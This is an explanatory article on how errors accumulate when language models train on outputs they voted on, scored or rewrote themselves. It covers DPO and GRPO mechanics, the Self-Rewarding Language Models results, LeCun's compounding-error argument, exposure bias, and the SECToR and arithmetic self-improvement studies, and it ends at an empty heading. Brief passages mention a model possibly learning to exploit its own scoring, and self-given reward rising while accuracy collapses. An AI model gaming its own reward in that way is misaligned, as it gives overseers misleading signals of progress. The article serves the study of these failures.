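# Error accumulation in iterated self-training and self-rewarding of language models

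## How a model trains on outputs it has labelled, scored or corrected itself

Self-training is a way to improve a machine-learning model using data the model produces itself. A language model generates answers to a set of prompts, and some procedure filters, labels, scores or rewrites them. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the accepted answers more probable. One pass through these steps is called a round, and developers may run many rounds in a row. In self-rewarding, a form of self-training, the model also scores its own answers, and the scores determine which answers the training reinforces.

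Developers train models on outputs the models have judged themselves mainly because gold labels, answers that a source outside the model has confirmed as correct, are expensive and require human labour. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, argues that direct human supervision cannot keep pace with the scale and complexity of what models now generate. But a model that marks its own work can mark a mistake as correct and then learn it. Researchers disagree about what happens over many rounds. Some hold that small mistakes compound, others that performance settles at a fixed level, and others that new data and outside checks limit the damage. The variety of the outputs and the positions they take can also change, even where accuracy does not.

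### One problem through two rounds

A model might be asked, "A jacket costs £80 after a 20% discount. What did it cost before?" The correct answer is £100. A common mistake is to add 20% to £80, which gives £96, and a worse one is to take off another 20%, which gives £64. Using invented numbers, we can say the model answers £100 with probability 0.60, £96 with probability 0.30 and £64 with probability 0.10.

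In the first round the model generates eight answers: five are £100, two are £96 and one is £64. Without a gold label, the procedure treats the most frequent answer, £100, as correct. £100 is now a pseudo-label, an answer that counts as correct only because the model produced or endorsed it. Training reinforces the five matching answers and discourages the other three, which moves the probabilities of £100, £96 and £64 to, say, 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. In the second round six answers are £100 and two are £96, so the procedure picks £100 again and training moves the probabilities to 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02.

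The model has improved without any outside information about the problem, through sharpening, a shift of probability toward outputs it already favoured. If the starting probabilities are swapped so that the modal answer, the one the model gives the highest probability, is £96, the same steps lead the model to give the wrong price nine times in ten after two rounds. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this failure, in which a popular wrong answer receives the reward and its share of the vote grows over rounds. If this happens on enough prompts, it can end in training collapse, a sharp fall in accuracy that often comes while the self-given reward is still rising.

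### Three sources of the training signal

The jacket example uses agreement among samples. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned this agreement into a majority-vote reward. The model samples 64 answers to a question, and the most frequent final answer becomes the pseudo-label. Each answer earns 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained on 32 of the 64 answers. With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. In each case, they trained the model on the benchmark's own questions, without the answers.

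*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of a wrong vote, bad luck in sampling and bias in the model's own majority. If the model answers £100 with probability 0.60 and £96 with probability 0.30, £96 still wins outright in about 12% of groups of eight, but in less than 1% of groups of 64. If the model's most probable answer is wrong, extra samples only make the vote more likely to choose it, and Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can in general identify this bias without outside supervision.

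Voting requires answers that can match, so it doesn't work for open-ended tasks such as writing a cover letter. For these tasks, the model can score its own answers instead. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the model under training as its own judge (a model that scores or ranks outputs), with a prompt that awards up to five points. Some methods instead use the probability that the model assigned to its answer, on the assumption that more confident answers are more likely to be correct. Yang and colleagues stress that a highly probable answer may still be wrong. Written scores have a different weakness, because a judge that overrates some feature, such as length, passes that preference into the training.

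The model can also rewrite its answer. It writes a draft, is prompted to criticise and improve it, and then trains on the revision, either as a target or as the preferred answer in a pair with the draft. Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, works partly in this way. Yuan and colleagues say that it uses a language model to give feedback on responses and refine them, and then trains a separate reward model on the resulting data. Rewriting can introduce an answer that the model has not yet sampled, whereas a vote or a score can only choose among existing samples. The new answer may correct £96 to £100, or it may change a correct £100 to £96.

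### What DPO and GRPO do to the probabilities

Once a signal exists, an algorithm has to turn it into a change of parameters. Two algorithms recur throughout the research on self-training.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works on pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the older practice of fitting a reward model to human preferences and then training the language model to earn a high reward without drifting far from a reference copy of itself. They showed that the best model under that objective already encodes the reward. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of an answer is β·log(π/π_ref), where π is the probability that the trained model gives the answer, π_ref is the probability under the frozen reference copy, and β sets how strongly the objective penalises drift. The prompt term cancels when one compares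 two answers to the same prompt, which leaves a loss that needs no separate reward model:

loss = −log σ( β·[ log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) ] )

Here w is the preferred answer, l is the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Lowering the loss widens the gap between the two log-ratios. A pair has more weight in the update when the model ranks it wrongly, and that weight falls slowly as the gap grows. In the jacket problem, with β at 0.1, raising the probability of £100 from 0.60 to 0.75 and lowering that of £96 from 0.30 to 0.20 reduces the pair's weight only from 0.50 to 0.48. The algorithm therefore continues to separate answers that the model already ranks correctly.

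Because the loss depends only on the gap, it can fall even as the preferred answer becomes less likely. Suppose that £100 falls from 0.60 to 0.40, £96 falls from 0.30 to 0.05, and £64 rises from 0.10 to 0.55. The gap is now wider than in the previous case, so the loss is lower. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and produced it with single prompts and one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at worst, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Displacement can also be harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", probability moved from "Yes" to "yes". Razin and colleagues trace the effect to pairs whose two answers the model represents similarly, which matters for self-training because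 both answers often come from the same model.

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the model samples several answers to one prompt and each answer receives a reward. The algorithm calculates an answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. In the first round of the jacket example, five rewards of 1 and three of 0 give an average of 0.625, so each £100 answer has an advantage of about +0.77 and each of the others about −1.29. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as entirely about an answer's value relative to its peers. A poor answer therefore gains probability if the others in its group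 are worse.

For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation of the group's rewards also sets the size of the update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that the update points from the incorrect answers toward the correct ones, is largest at an even split and is zero when all the rewards agree. Groups that give no update are common when answers to hard prompts are scored against a real answer key. *Where Groups Split* (2026) calculates that a model with a 5% chance of success gets no update from about 66% of its groups of eight, nearly always because all eight answers are wrong. A majority vote removes this safeguard against training on wrong answers. If eight wrong answers are not all identical, the vote still produces a winner, and the update moves the model toward it. With a majority vote, the update is zero only when all eight samples agree, which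 happens in under 2% of groups when the model's most likely answer has probability 0.60 and in 43% when it has 0.90.

GRPO also includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model. *DeepSeekMath*'s iterative version of the algorithm resets the reference to the current model at the start of each iteration, so the penalty limits how far the model moves in one iteration but sets no fixed limit on the total distance over many.

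### Self-Rewarding Language Models

The best-known early attempt to run the whole loop with a model as its own judge came from Meta and New York University in January 2024. Yuan and colleagues started with the openly available 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and trained three successive versions. They trained the first by ordinary supervised fine-tuning on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. A copy of Llama 2 fine-tuned on the instructions alone wrote the grading examples, and Yuan and colleagues kept only those whose scores agreed with human rankings of the answers. Only the second and third versions were trained using scores without that human check, so the three iterations contain two rounds of self-rewarding.

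In each of those rounds the current model wrote four answers to every new prompt. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the prompts. The current model then graded each answer out of five, three times, and Yuan and colleagues averaged the grades. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair for DPO unless their scores tied. This gave 3,964 pairs for iteration 2 and 6,942 for iteration 3.

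| Iteration | New training data | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length (no unit given) | Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human-written answers, and model-written gradings that agreed with human rankings | 9.94% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| 2 | Pairs scored by iteration 1 | 15.38% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| 3 | Pairs scored by iteration 2 | 20.44% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

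The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares two answers. It doubled, but the length of the answers slightly more than doubled. Evaluators like GPT-4 tend to rate longer answers higher, so the win rates do not show how much of the gain is quality. Yuan and colleagues also rated answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and saw the same ordering, but length could have influenced them too. The last column is better evidence because it compares the model's judgements with human rankings that the training did not use. The improvement there is real but small. The grading examples had a larger effect, raising agreement from 65.1% to 78.7% before self-rewarding began. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.27% to 57.70% between iterations 1 and 3.

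Two side experiments by Yuan and colleagues show that their training loop depended on the grading examples and on the contrast between better and worse answers. When they left out the grading examples, the model scored most answers 4 out of 5. Ties eliminated most of the pairs, leaving only 541 and 429 for the two rounds. When they dropped the rejected answers and fine-tuned on 11,254 answers with a perfect score, the model did no better than the supervised baseline (29% wins against 30%).

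Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary. They "only ran three iterations in a single setting", had not established whether the model could learn to exploit its own scoring, and had done no safety evaluation. They expected the improvement to saturate in realistic settings. Later methods changed the judging role in particular. Meta-Rewarding, described in a survey by Yang and colleagues, has the model compare its own judgments and trains the judging role alongside the answering role. Yang and colleagues add that many methods in this family still rely on human-written prompts, supervised starting data or a human-designed grading format.

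### Three kinds of repetition

Arguments about accumulating error often run together three processes that carry a mistake forward in different places.

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If a solution to the jacket problem opens with "20% of £80 is £16", the natural next line is "£80 plus £16 is £96". The mistake affects only that answer, because writing it doesn't change the model's parameters and the next prompt doesn't include its text.

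A fixed model can also rewrite a text many times, using each output as the next input. Its parameters do not change, so anything that builds up exists only in the text.

Between rounds of training, the model's parameters carry errors forward, even though the sampled answers may be discarded. The same parameters also produce the answers to every other prompt, so an error learned from one prompt can affect others. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a small-scale example in which one DPO step on one pair raised the probability of the preferred answer and of answers similar in meaning, with a negligible effect on unrelated ones. A wrong rule about discounts may thus spread to questions about tax or interest. In a chain of reasoning steps, the generated text carries the error instead, so a proof that errors multiply along the chain does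 not by itself establish that they multiply over rounds of training.

### Entropy, diversity and polarisation

Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution is spread. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is the sum of −p·log₂ p, in bits. A model that always gave the same answer would have an entropy of zero. The jacket model's entropy over its three answers falls from 1.30 bits to 0.99 after one round and 0.54 after two. These figures are the same whether £100 or £96 becomes more likely, so a fall in entropy doesn't show whether the model has become more accurate.

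Researchers also compute entropy over the next token, which can differ from entropy over final answers. For example, if ten solutions are worded differently but all end in £100, the entropy over final answers is zero even though the entropy over tokens is high.

Diversity is the broader term for how varied a model's outputs are. One simple measure is the chance that two samples differ, which in the example drops from 0.54 to 0.40 and then to 0.18. To measure diversity in essays or opinions, the researcher must first decide what counts as different, for instance by grouping texts with the same meaning. Loss of diversity is the early stage of model collapse, in which successive models trained on earlier models' outputs lose rare outputs first and quality later.

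Polarisation concerns where outputs lie on a scale of opinion, and the word has two senses. Suppose −1 is complete opposition to a tax and +1 is complete support. In the first sense, a model's outputs move toward one end of the scale. If three samples sit at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 before training and at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 afterwards, their average rises from 0.2 to 0.8 but their spread is unchanged. In the second sense, two models move apart. If one goes from −0.1 to −0.7 and the other from 0.1 to 0.7, the distance between them grows from 0.2 to 1.4 while their joint average stays at zero. Diversity can also vanish without polarisation, as when samples at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 all move to 0.

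## The argument that errors grow with the length of a trajectory

The best-known argument that a language model's errors compound concerns a single long answer. The computer scientist Yann LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, defined e as the probability that a newly written token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If no later token can bring the answer back, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

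P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e at 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is correct with probability 0.37, and an answer of 1,000 tokens with probability of about 1 in 23,000. Halving e only doubles the length a model can manage at a given reliability. LeCun concluded that language models of this kind are "doomed" and that nobody can fix the problem without a major redesign. He used the same word at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still starts from the premise that a model cannot roll back an early mistake, which may then spread through the rest of its reasoning.

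The same formula can also support optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solved it for length. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never recovers from a mistake, the longest task it can complete with probability s is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For an even chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement that looks negligible on a short test therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer. The formula sets no fixed limit on task length, so how serious the problem is depends on how small the error rate e can become.

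### Copying a teacher

Researchers in robotics had met a related problem years earlier in imitation learning, where a program learns to act from recordings of an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the program to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the learner's total error can grow with the square of the length of the task.

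For example, suppose a learner is trained to steer a car by watching an expert who always stays in the middle of the road. In such positions, the learner steers wrongly with probability ε at each step. Over T steps, it has about T chances to make a first mistake. That mistake takes it toward the verge, where it has no examples from the expert, so it may steer wrongly at every remaining step, of which there are up to T. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at worst of order T²ε. With ε at 0.001 and T at 100, the learner would make 0.1 mistakes on average if one mistake did not lead to others, and about 4.9 if every step after the first mistake also went wrong. Doubling T to 200 raises the second figure to about 18.8, nearly four times as many. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the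 bound is tight, meaning that cloning does this badly on some problems.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), takes training examples from the positions the learner itself reaches. The learner drives, the expert states what it would have done in each position, and the learner then trains on all the examples collected so far. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert as answering whether it agrees with the learner's action and, if not, what the learner should have done. After a few rounds, the data include examples of cars near the verge, with the correct way back to the middle.

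For a learner trained this way, the extra cost is at most uTε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the later cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can get the car back to the middle within a few steps, u stays small however long the drive is, and the bound grows in proportion to T. If one wrong turn sends the car off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with T².

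DAgger trains a learner over many rounds on situations that the learner's own actions produce. Self-training does the same, but its labels also come from the learner, whereas DAgger's come from an expert. A model that trains on its own solutions to the jacket problem does practise on the mistakes it tends to make, but nothing in the loop guarantees that it labels them as mistakes.

Later work weakened the claim that the shortfall of plain cloning relative to the expert must grow quadratically with trajectory length. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a learner by −log of the probability it gave to the expert's action. Language models normally train with the same loss. They proved that, for a fixed number of demonstrations, the shortfall grows only linearly with length if three conditions hold: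 the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner uses the same parameters at every step, and some setting of those parameters reproduces the expert. Under those conditions, labels on the learner's own states bring no further improvement in general. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task once the researchers put rewards on a common scale.

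Human writing doesn't meet the first of the three conditions, because a person can continue the same sentence in many ways. Foster and colleagues proved that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when the expert acts partly at random, although a condition similar to a small u again reduces it to linear growth. In their text generation tests, performance was largely independent of length, though they describe these results as more nuanced than those for the other tasks.

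### Exposure bias

In ordinary training, a language model learns much like the cloned driver. It predicts each token of a text from the real tokens before it, a procedure called teacher forcing. When the model writes, it predicts from its own earlier tokens, which may be unlike anything in the training data. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, proved that teacher forcing is behaviour cloning with a particular choice of loss, so the error bounds for behaviour cloning also apply to it. If the model's average error per token is ε when the preceding text is real, its total error over T tokens of its own text lies between Tε, where errors do not accumulate, and T²ε.

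They then measured where a real model falls between these two limits. They gave the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and let it continue each passage to at most 512 tokens. A copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same collection stood in for the ideal writer. The accumulated error grew nearly quadratically with length, as the theory predicts, but stayed much closer to the lower limit than to the upper one, which is 512 times the lower limit for a text of 512 tokens. The total error was 61% above the lower limit when the model always chose the most probable token, and 39% above it when the model sampled tokens at random according to their probabilities.

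### Are errors independent?

LeCun's formula does not require errors to be independent, although critics often object that it does. If e is the chance of going wrong when everything so far is right, the chain rule of probability gives the product without assuming independence. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a similar product. Clustering among later mistakes doesn't affect the formula either, because it assumes that the first mistake already ruins the answer.

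Dependence matters more when somebody estimates e as an average over many prompts. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with an error rate of 0.0002 per token, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.0198, so the average is 0.01. At 1,000 tokens, the model answers about 82% of the easy prompts correctly and almost none of the hard ones, for an overall success rate of 41%. The formula with e = 0.01 gives 0.004%.

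Dependence between steps also affects the number of mistakes in an answer, and experiments found that one mistake makes others more likely. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, asked models for the last digit of a product of two five-digit numbers. This digit depends only on the last digits of the two factors. Yet when they supplied all the earlier digits correctly instead of letting the model write them, the average probability that Llama 2-13B gave to the right digit over ten problems rose from 0.13 to 0.43. For Mistral-7B, it rose from 0.22 to 0.55.

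Sinha and colleagues tested the effect over longer tasks, using a task simple enough that neither missing knowledge nor poor planning could explain the errors. The prompt contained a list of five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In each turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its value and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns.

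To find the cause, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start even when the history had no errors, which they attribute to the length of the context. It fell further as the share of errors rose. They call this further drop self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text will follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes. Larger models were no less prone to it. For these models e rises along the trajectory, so a formula that uses its value from the first few steps underestimates later errors.

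Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, showed no self-conditioning in the same study. They also completed far longer tasks in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it answered directly, while R1, its thinking version, executed more than 100. By September 2025, GPT-5 had passed 2,100 steps, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, had reached 432. At a constant error rate of 1% per step, a run of 2,100 steps would be free of mistakes about once in 1.5 billion attempts. GPT-5's uncorrected error rate on this task must therefore be far below 1%, but the result doesn't establish whether it makes fewer mistakes or repairs more of them. The task, adding up numbers from a list, is also much easier than most work that takes 2,000 steps.

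### Do all steps carry the same risk?

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that they do not. On their account a small share of tokens, the key tokens, carry the facts, logical connectives and changes of topic on which the rest depends. The remaining tokens follow from grammar and from what is already on the page, and become easier to predict as the text grows. With k key tokens among n, the formula becomes

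P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non the much smaller rate on the others.

Concentrating the risk in fewer tokens does not by itself raise the chance of a correct answer. Suppose that 90 of 1,000 tokens are key, that each has an error rate of 1/9 and that the others are always right. The average error rate is again 0.01, and the chance of a correct answer is 0.00002, slightly lower than when all tokens have the same error rate. The chance would improve if the number of key tokens, k, grew more slowly than the text. If k is the square root of n and e_key is 0.1, the chance of a correct answer is 0.35 for 100 tokens, about the same as in LeCun's case, but 0.03 for 1,000 tokens rather than 0.00004. If k stops growing, the risk of a wrong answer stops growing too.

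Arbuzov and colleagues offer this slower growth as a hypothesis. They rely most on the measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context, but if that share is constant, the number of key tokens grows in proportion to the length of the text. They also acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, so their curves are based on supporting evidence rather than fitted to data.

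Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a more conditional result theoretically, one that depends on how strongly the tokens of an output depend on one another. The accumulated error has an upper bound when the dependence is mostly between nearby tokens, as Majumdar assumes of computer code, but a lower bound when distant tokens depend on each other, as in free-form writing. If this is right, no single law describes how error grows with length in every kind of text.

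### Can a model recover?

LeCun's argument depends mostly on the assumption that a wrong token can't be corrected later. This is nearly true when only one exact sequence of tokens is acceptable, and *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) uses that case to derive the formula. But a solution to the jacket problem can contain a wrong step and still end with the right answer, for example by reaching £96, checking that 20% off £96 is not £80, and then correcting the answer to £100.

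Whether a model recovers from its mistakes depends on its training. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the problem to the training data, not to writing one token at a time. Books seldom contain a mistake followed by its correction, so a model trained on them has few examples of recovery to copy. The post describes a hypothetical dataset in which people insert model-written errors into physics books and then write the corrections, which amounts to DAgger for text. According to the post, a large enough dataset of this kind will probably never exist. Training on a model's own solutions easily supplies the mistakes but still requires a source of corrections.

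Recovery can also come from outside the model. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that the formula assumes the model is almost always right when the text so far is right. In that case, a separate program could check each step, go back after an error and try again.

Liu and colleagues calculate what such checks can achieve. In their scheme a checker accepts or rejects each step, and the model makes up to R attempts at it. Let ρ be the highest chance that the checker rejects an attempt, and α the highest error rate among the steps it accepts. The chance that all N steps are right is then at least

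[(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N

In their hypothetical example of 100 steps, the checker rejects half of all attempts, the model may try each step up to 12 times, and 0.02% of accepted steps are wrong. The guaranteed probability of success exceeds 0.956, and the whole task takes fewer than 200 attempts on average. Checking replaces the per-step error rate e with a much smaller number, but the guarantee still decays exponentially with length. With the same values, it falls to about 0.64 for 1,000 steps.

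More attempts do not improve α, because the loop moves on as soon as the checker accepts an attempt. To guarantee 95% reliability over 100 steps, at most about one accepted step in 2,000 may be wrong. When a model checks its own work, it can miss the same kinds of errors it makes when solving, which makes α worse. The experiments by Liu and colleagues use a different procedure and do not test the guarantee directly.

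LeCun could reply that adding a checker is the redesign he asked for. That reply works better for external checkers than for thinking models, which still generate one token at a time. So the disagreement is partly about which systems the argument covers.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also describe a failure that does not depend on length. In their task, several paths lead away from a central point, and the model must list the points along the one path that reaches a given goal. During training it sees the correct points so far, so it can find nearly every next point by following the only connection onward. Only the choice of path at the start requires looking ahead to the goal, and because the shortcut explains all the other points, the model learns little about making that choice. Both architectures they trained failed. A model that guesses among five paths is right one time in five, however long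 the paths are. Training the model to predict several tokens at once solved the problem in some settings.

### From steps to rounds

A small invented example puts recovery into the formula. Suppose that at each step a correct answer goes wrong with probability 0.01 and a wrong one returns to the right course with probability 0.1. The share of wrong answers then changes from step to step according to

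error(t+1) = a × error(t) + b

with a at 0.89 and b at 0.01. It rises toward 0.09 and stays there, however long the answers become. LeCun's formula is the case without recovery, in which a is 0.99 and the error creeps toward 1.

The same equation can describe rounds of training if t is the number of rounds and the error is the share of prompts that the model answers incorrectly. This is only an illustration, since no one has derived the equation as a law for language models. The table uses an initial error of 0.01 and b = 0.01.

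| Round | a = 0.8 | a = 1 | a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 0.037 | 0.060 | 0.099 |
| 10 | 0.046 | 0.110 | 0.322 |
| 13 | 0.048 | 0.140 | 0.592 |

When a is 0.8, the error settles at b/(1 − a), which is 0.05. When a is 1.2, it passes 0.5 in round 13. The three columns are hard to tell apart after one round, so an experiment that stops after two or three rounds gives little evidence about which of them a loop is following.

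The number b stands for new mistakes that would appear even if the model had made none before. They can come from an unlucky vote or from a side effect of the update, such as likelihood displacement.

The number *a* is how many wrong answers each current wrong answer causes in the next round. It includes the original mistake, if training keeps it, and any mistakes it spreads to related prompts. Corrections lower *a*. For example, if a wrong rule about discounts survives and also spoils one tax question in five, *a* is 1.2. If a filter removes a third of such mistakes before training, *a* falls to 0.8. Proofs that the loop converges, including the contraction theorem, require the equivalent of *a* to stay below 1.

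A single value of a averages over prompts that behave differently. As in the jacket example, the error shrinks on prompts where the most common answer is right and grows on those where it is wrong, so the average depends on how many prompts there are of each kind. The value of a must also change over time, because if it stayed at 1.2, the error would exceed 1 in round 16, which is impossible.

The value of a cannot exceed 1 within one answer, because an answer that has already gone wrong cannot count as wrong twice. It can exceed 1 between rounds, because one learned mistake can spoil the answers to other prompts, so errors can grow faster over rounds than in LeCun's formula. Filtering between rounds can also keep errors from growing at all, because a discarded wrong answer teaches the model nothing, and one used as a rejected example teaches it what to avoid.

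Length still matters to the loop, because longer solutions leave more wrong answers for the filter to catch. Suppose the error rate is 0.01 per step with no recovery, and the filter accepts every correct solution and 5% of the wrong ones. For solutions of 100 steps, 37% are correct before filtering and about 8% of the accepted ones are wrong. For solutions of 1,000 steps, correct ones are so rare that more than 99.9% of the accepted ones are wrong. A loop that moves to longer problems, as SECToR does with addition, therefore needs a filter that becomes stricter or a model whose error rate per step falls.

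## The case that wrong self-given labels compound

SECToR (Self-Education via Chain-of-Thought Reasoning) was an early self-training loop that ran for more than twenty rounds before it failed. Zhang and Parkes (2023) used it in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Is a Policy Improvement Operator* to teach a small language model to add long numbers. They tried to prevent what they called error avalanching, in which a model makes a small mistake, the next version trains on it, and the mistakes multiply over a few rounds until accuracy breaks down. They blamed error avalanching for the failure of earlier self-training methods to keep improving beyond a few rounds.

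### From 6 digits to 28

Zhang and Parkes used a 582-million-parameter version of ByT5, a model that reads text one character at a time. They first trained it on correct, script-generated sums of up to six digits, in a fast and a slow form. In fast addition, the model writes the answer directly, while in slow addition it does one step of the method taught in schools, adding the last digit of each number and writing down the shorter sum that remains. After this training, slow addition worked almost perfectly on numbers one digit longer than any the model had seen, but fast addition worked poorly.

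From seven digits onward, the model produced all the new training data. It used slow steps to work out longer sums, and the next version trained to give the same answers fast. The loop moved on to sums one digit longer when the model reached 75% accuracy in fast addition and 100% in slow addition on a test of 128 problems of each type.

Two consistency checks determine which answers enter the training data. In the first, simplify-then-guess, the model shortens the sum up to five times and guesses the full answer after each shortening. The most frequent guess becomes the pseudo-label. A mistake in the fourth step cannot affect the first three guesses, but it would ruin an answer that depended on every step. In the second, the model solves both a + b and b + a, and the procedure discards the pair if the answers differ.

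Zhang and Parkes compared the error rates of labels made in different ways. Fast addition alone gave extremely high error rates on longer sums. Slow steps alone gave lower rates, simplify-then-guess gave lower rates still, and the second check reduced them further. Without the checks, accuracy fell severely within a few rounds.

With both checks, the model completed 22 rounds, reached 28 digits and failed at 29. The final version was right on at least 98% of sums of up to 29 digits, but on only 52% at 32 digits and 2% at 34. Zhang and Parkes attribute the end of the run to accumulated errors and speculate that a larger model or a stronger check would have extended it. Two other runs stopped earlier. A 300-million-parameter model that started with correct sums of up to eight digits reached 24 and failed at 25, and a second run of the larger model, starting from five digits, reached 21.

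A consistency check misses mistakes that the model makes consistently. Suppose the model gets one sum in ten wrong. If its mistakes on a + b and b + a are unrelated, both answers are wrong for one pair in 100. Even if the two wrong answers match in half of those pairs, only about 0.6% of the accepted sums are wrong. If the model makes the same mistake in both orders, every wrong sum passes and the error rate among accepted sums stays at 10%. Zhang and Parkes suspected a related weakness in their first check. When each was followed by the a + b test, plain slow working did about as well as simplify-then-guess for the larger model, perhaps because the five guesses tended to share errors.

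### Measuring an avalanche

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues studied the same failure in more detail in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025). They trained models with 14 million parameters on correct solutions to easy problems, then used each version to label slightly harder problems for training the next. In one task, reversed addition, the model reads and writes numbers with the last digit first, which makes carrying easier. The model produced in each round was usually less accurate on sums one digit longer than n than its training labels were on n-digit sums.

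That comparison mixes the damage from bad labels with the added difficulty of longer sums. In the equation from the previous section, the added difficulty belongs to *b*, the new mistakes of each round, and the damage from bad labels belongs to *a*, the number of wrong answers that each existing one causes. To isolate the effect of bad labels, Lee and colleagues put artificial errors into the labels at round 5 or round 20 and ran five more rounds. Accuracy held up until the share of wrong labels passed a certain level, then crashed. So *a* depended on how common errors were, staying low while they were rare and rising once they were common.

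The threshold was higher at round 20 than at round 5, so a loop that had run well for longer could tolerate more wrong labels. Dropped digits and digits that were off by one, which resemble the model's own mistakes, did more harm than random numbers of the right length. This may be because a model can learn a regular mistake as a rule and apply it to new sums, but can only memorise a random one.

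Lee and colleagues found that their models memorised mistakes. When they retested the models on 19-digit sums with wrong labels, accuracy fell further in later rounds, so repeated training had entrenched the errors. The same models often went on to add longer numbers correctly, as if the bad examples were exceptions. A mistake can therefore persist for many rounds without causing others.

Whether a loop needed a filter depended on the task. In reversed addition, the model progressed from 16 digits to 100 without one. In ordinary addition, starting from 10 digits, its performance deteriorated after a few unfiltered rounds. When Lee and colleagues discarded answers that were clearly shorter than the longest in their batch, the loop ran for 60 rounds and kept accuracy above 98% on numbers of up to 70 digits. For multiplication, the model started from five-digit numbers, and seven unfiltered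 rounds brought accuracy on pairs of six-digit numbers to only 13.7%.

Lee and colleagues then added a vote among five models trained from different random starting points, keeping an answer only if at least four of them gave it. This raised the accuracy of the labels for five-digit by six-digit products from 31% to 93.3%. With both the vote and the length rule, the models reached nearly perfect nine-digit multiplication by round 31. These results show that error avalanches are avoidable in arithmetic, although it helped that every round also included the original correct examples and that five separately trained models share fewer mistakes than five samples from one model.

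### How a wrong majority grows

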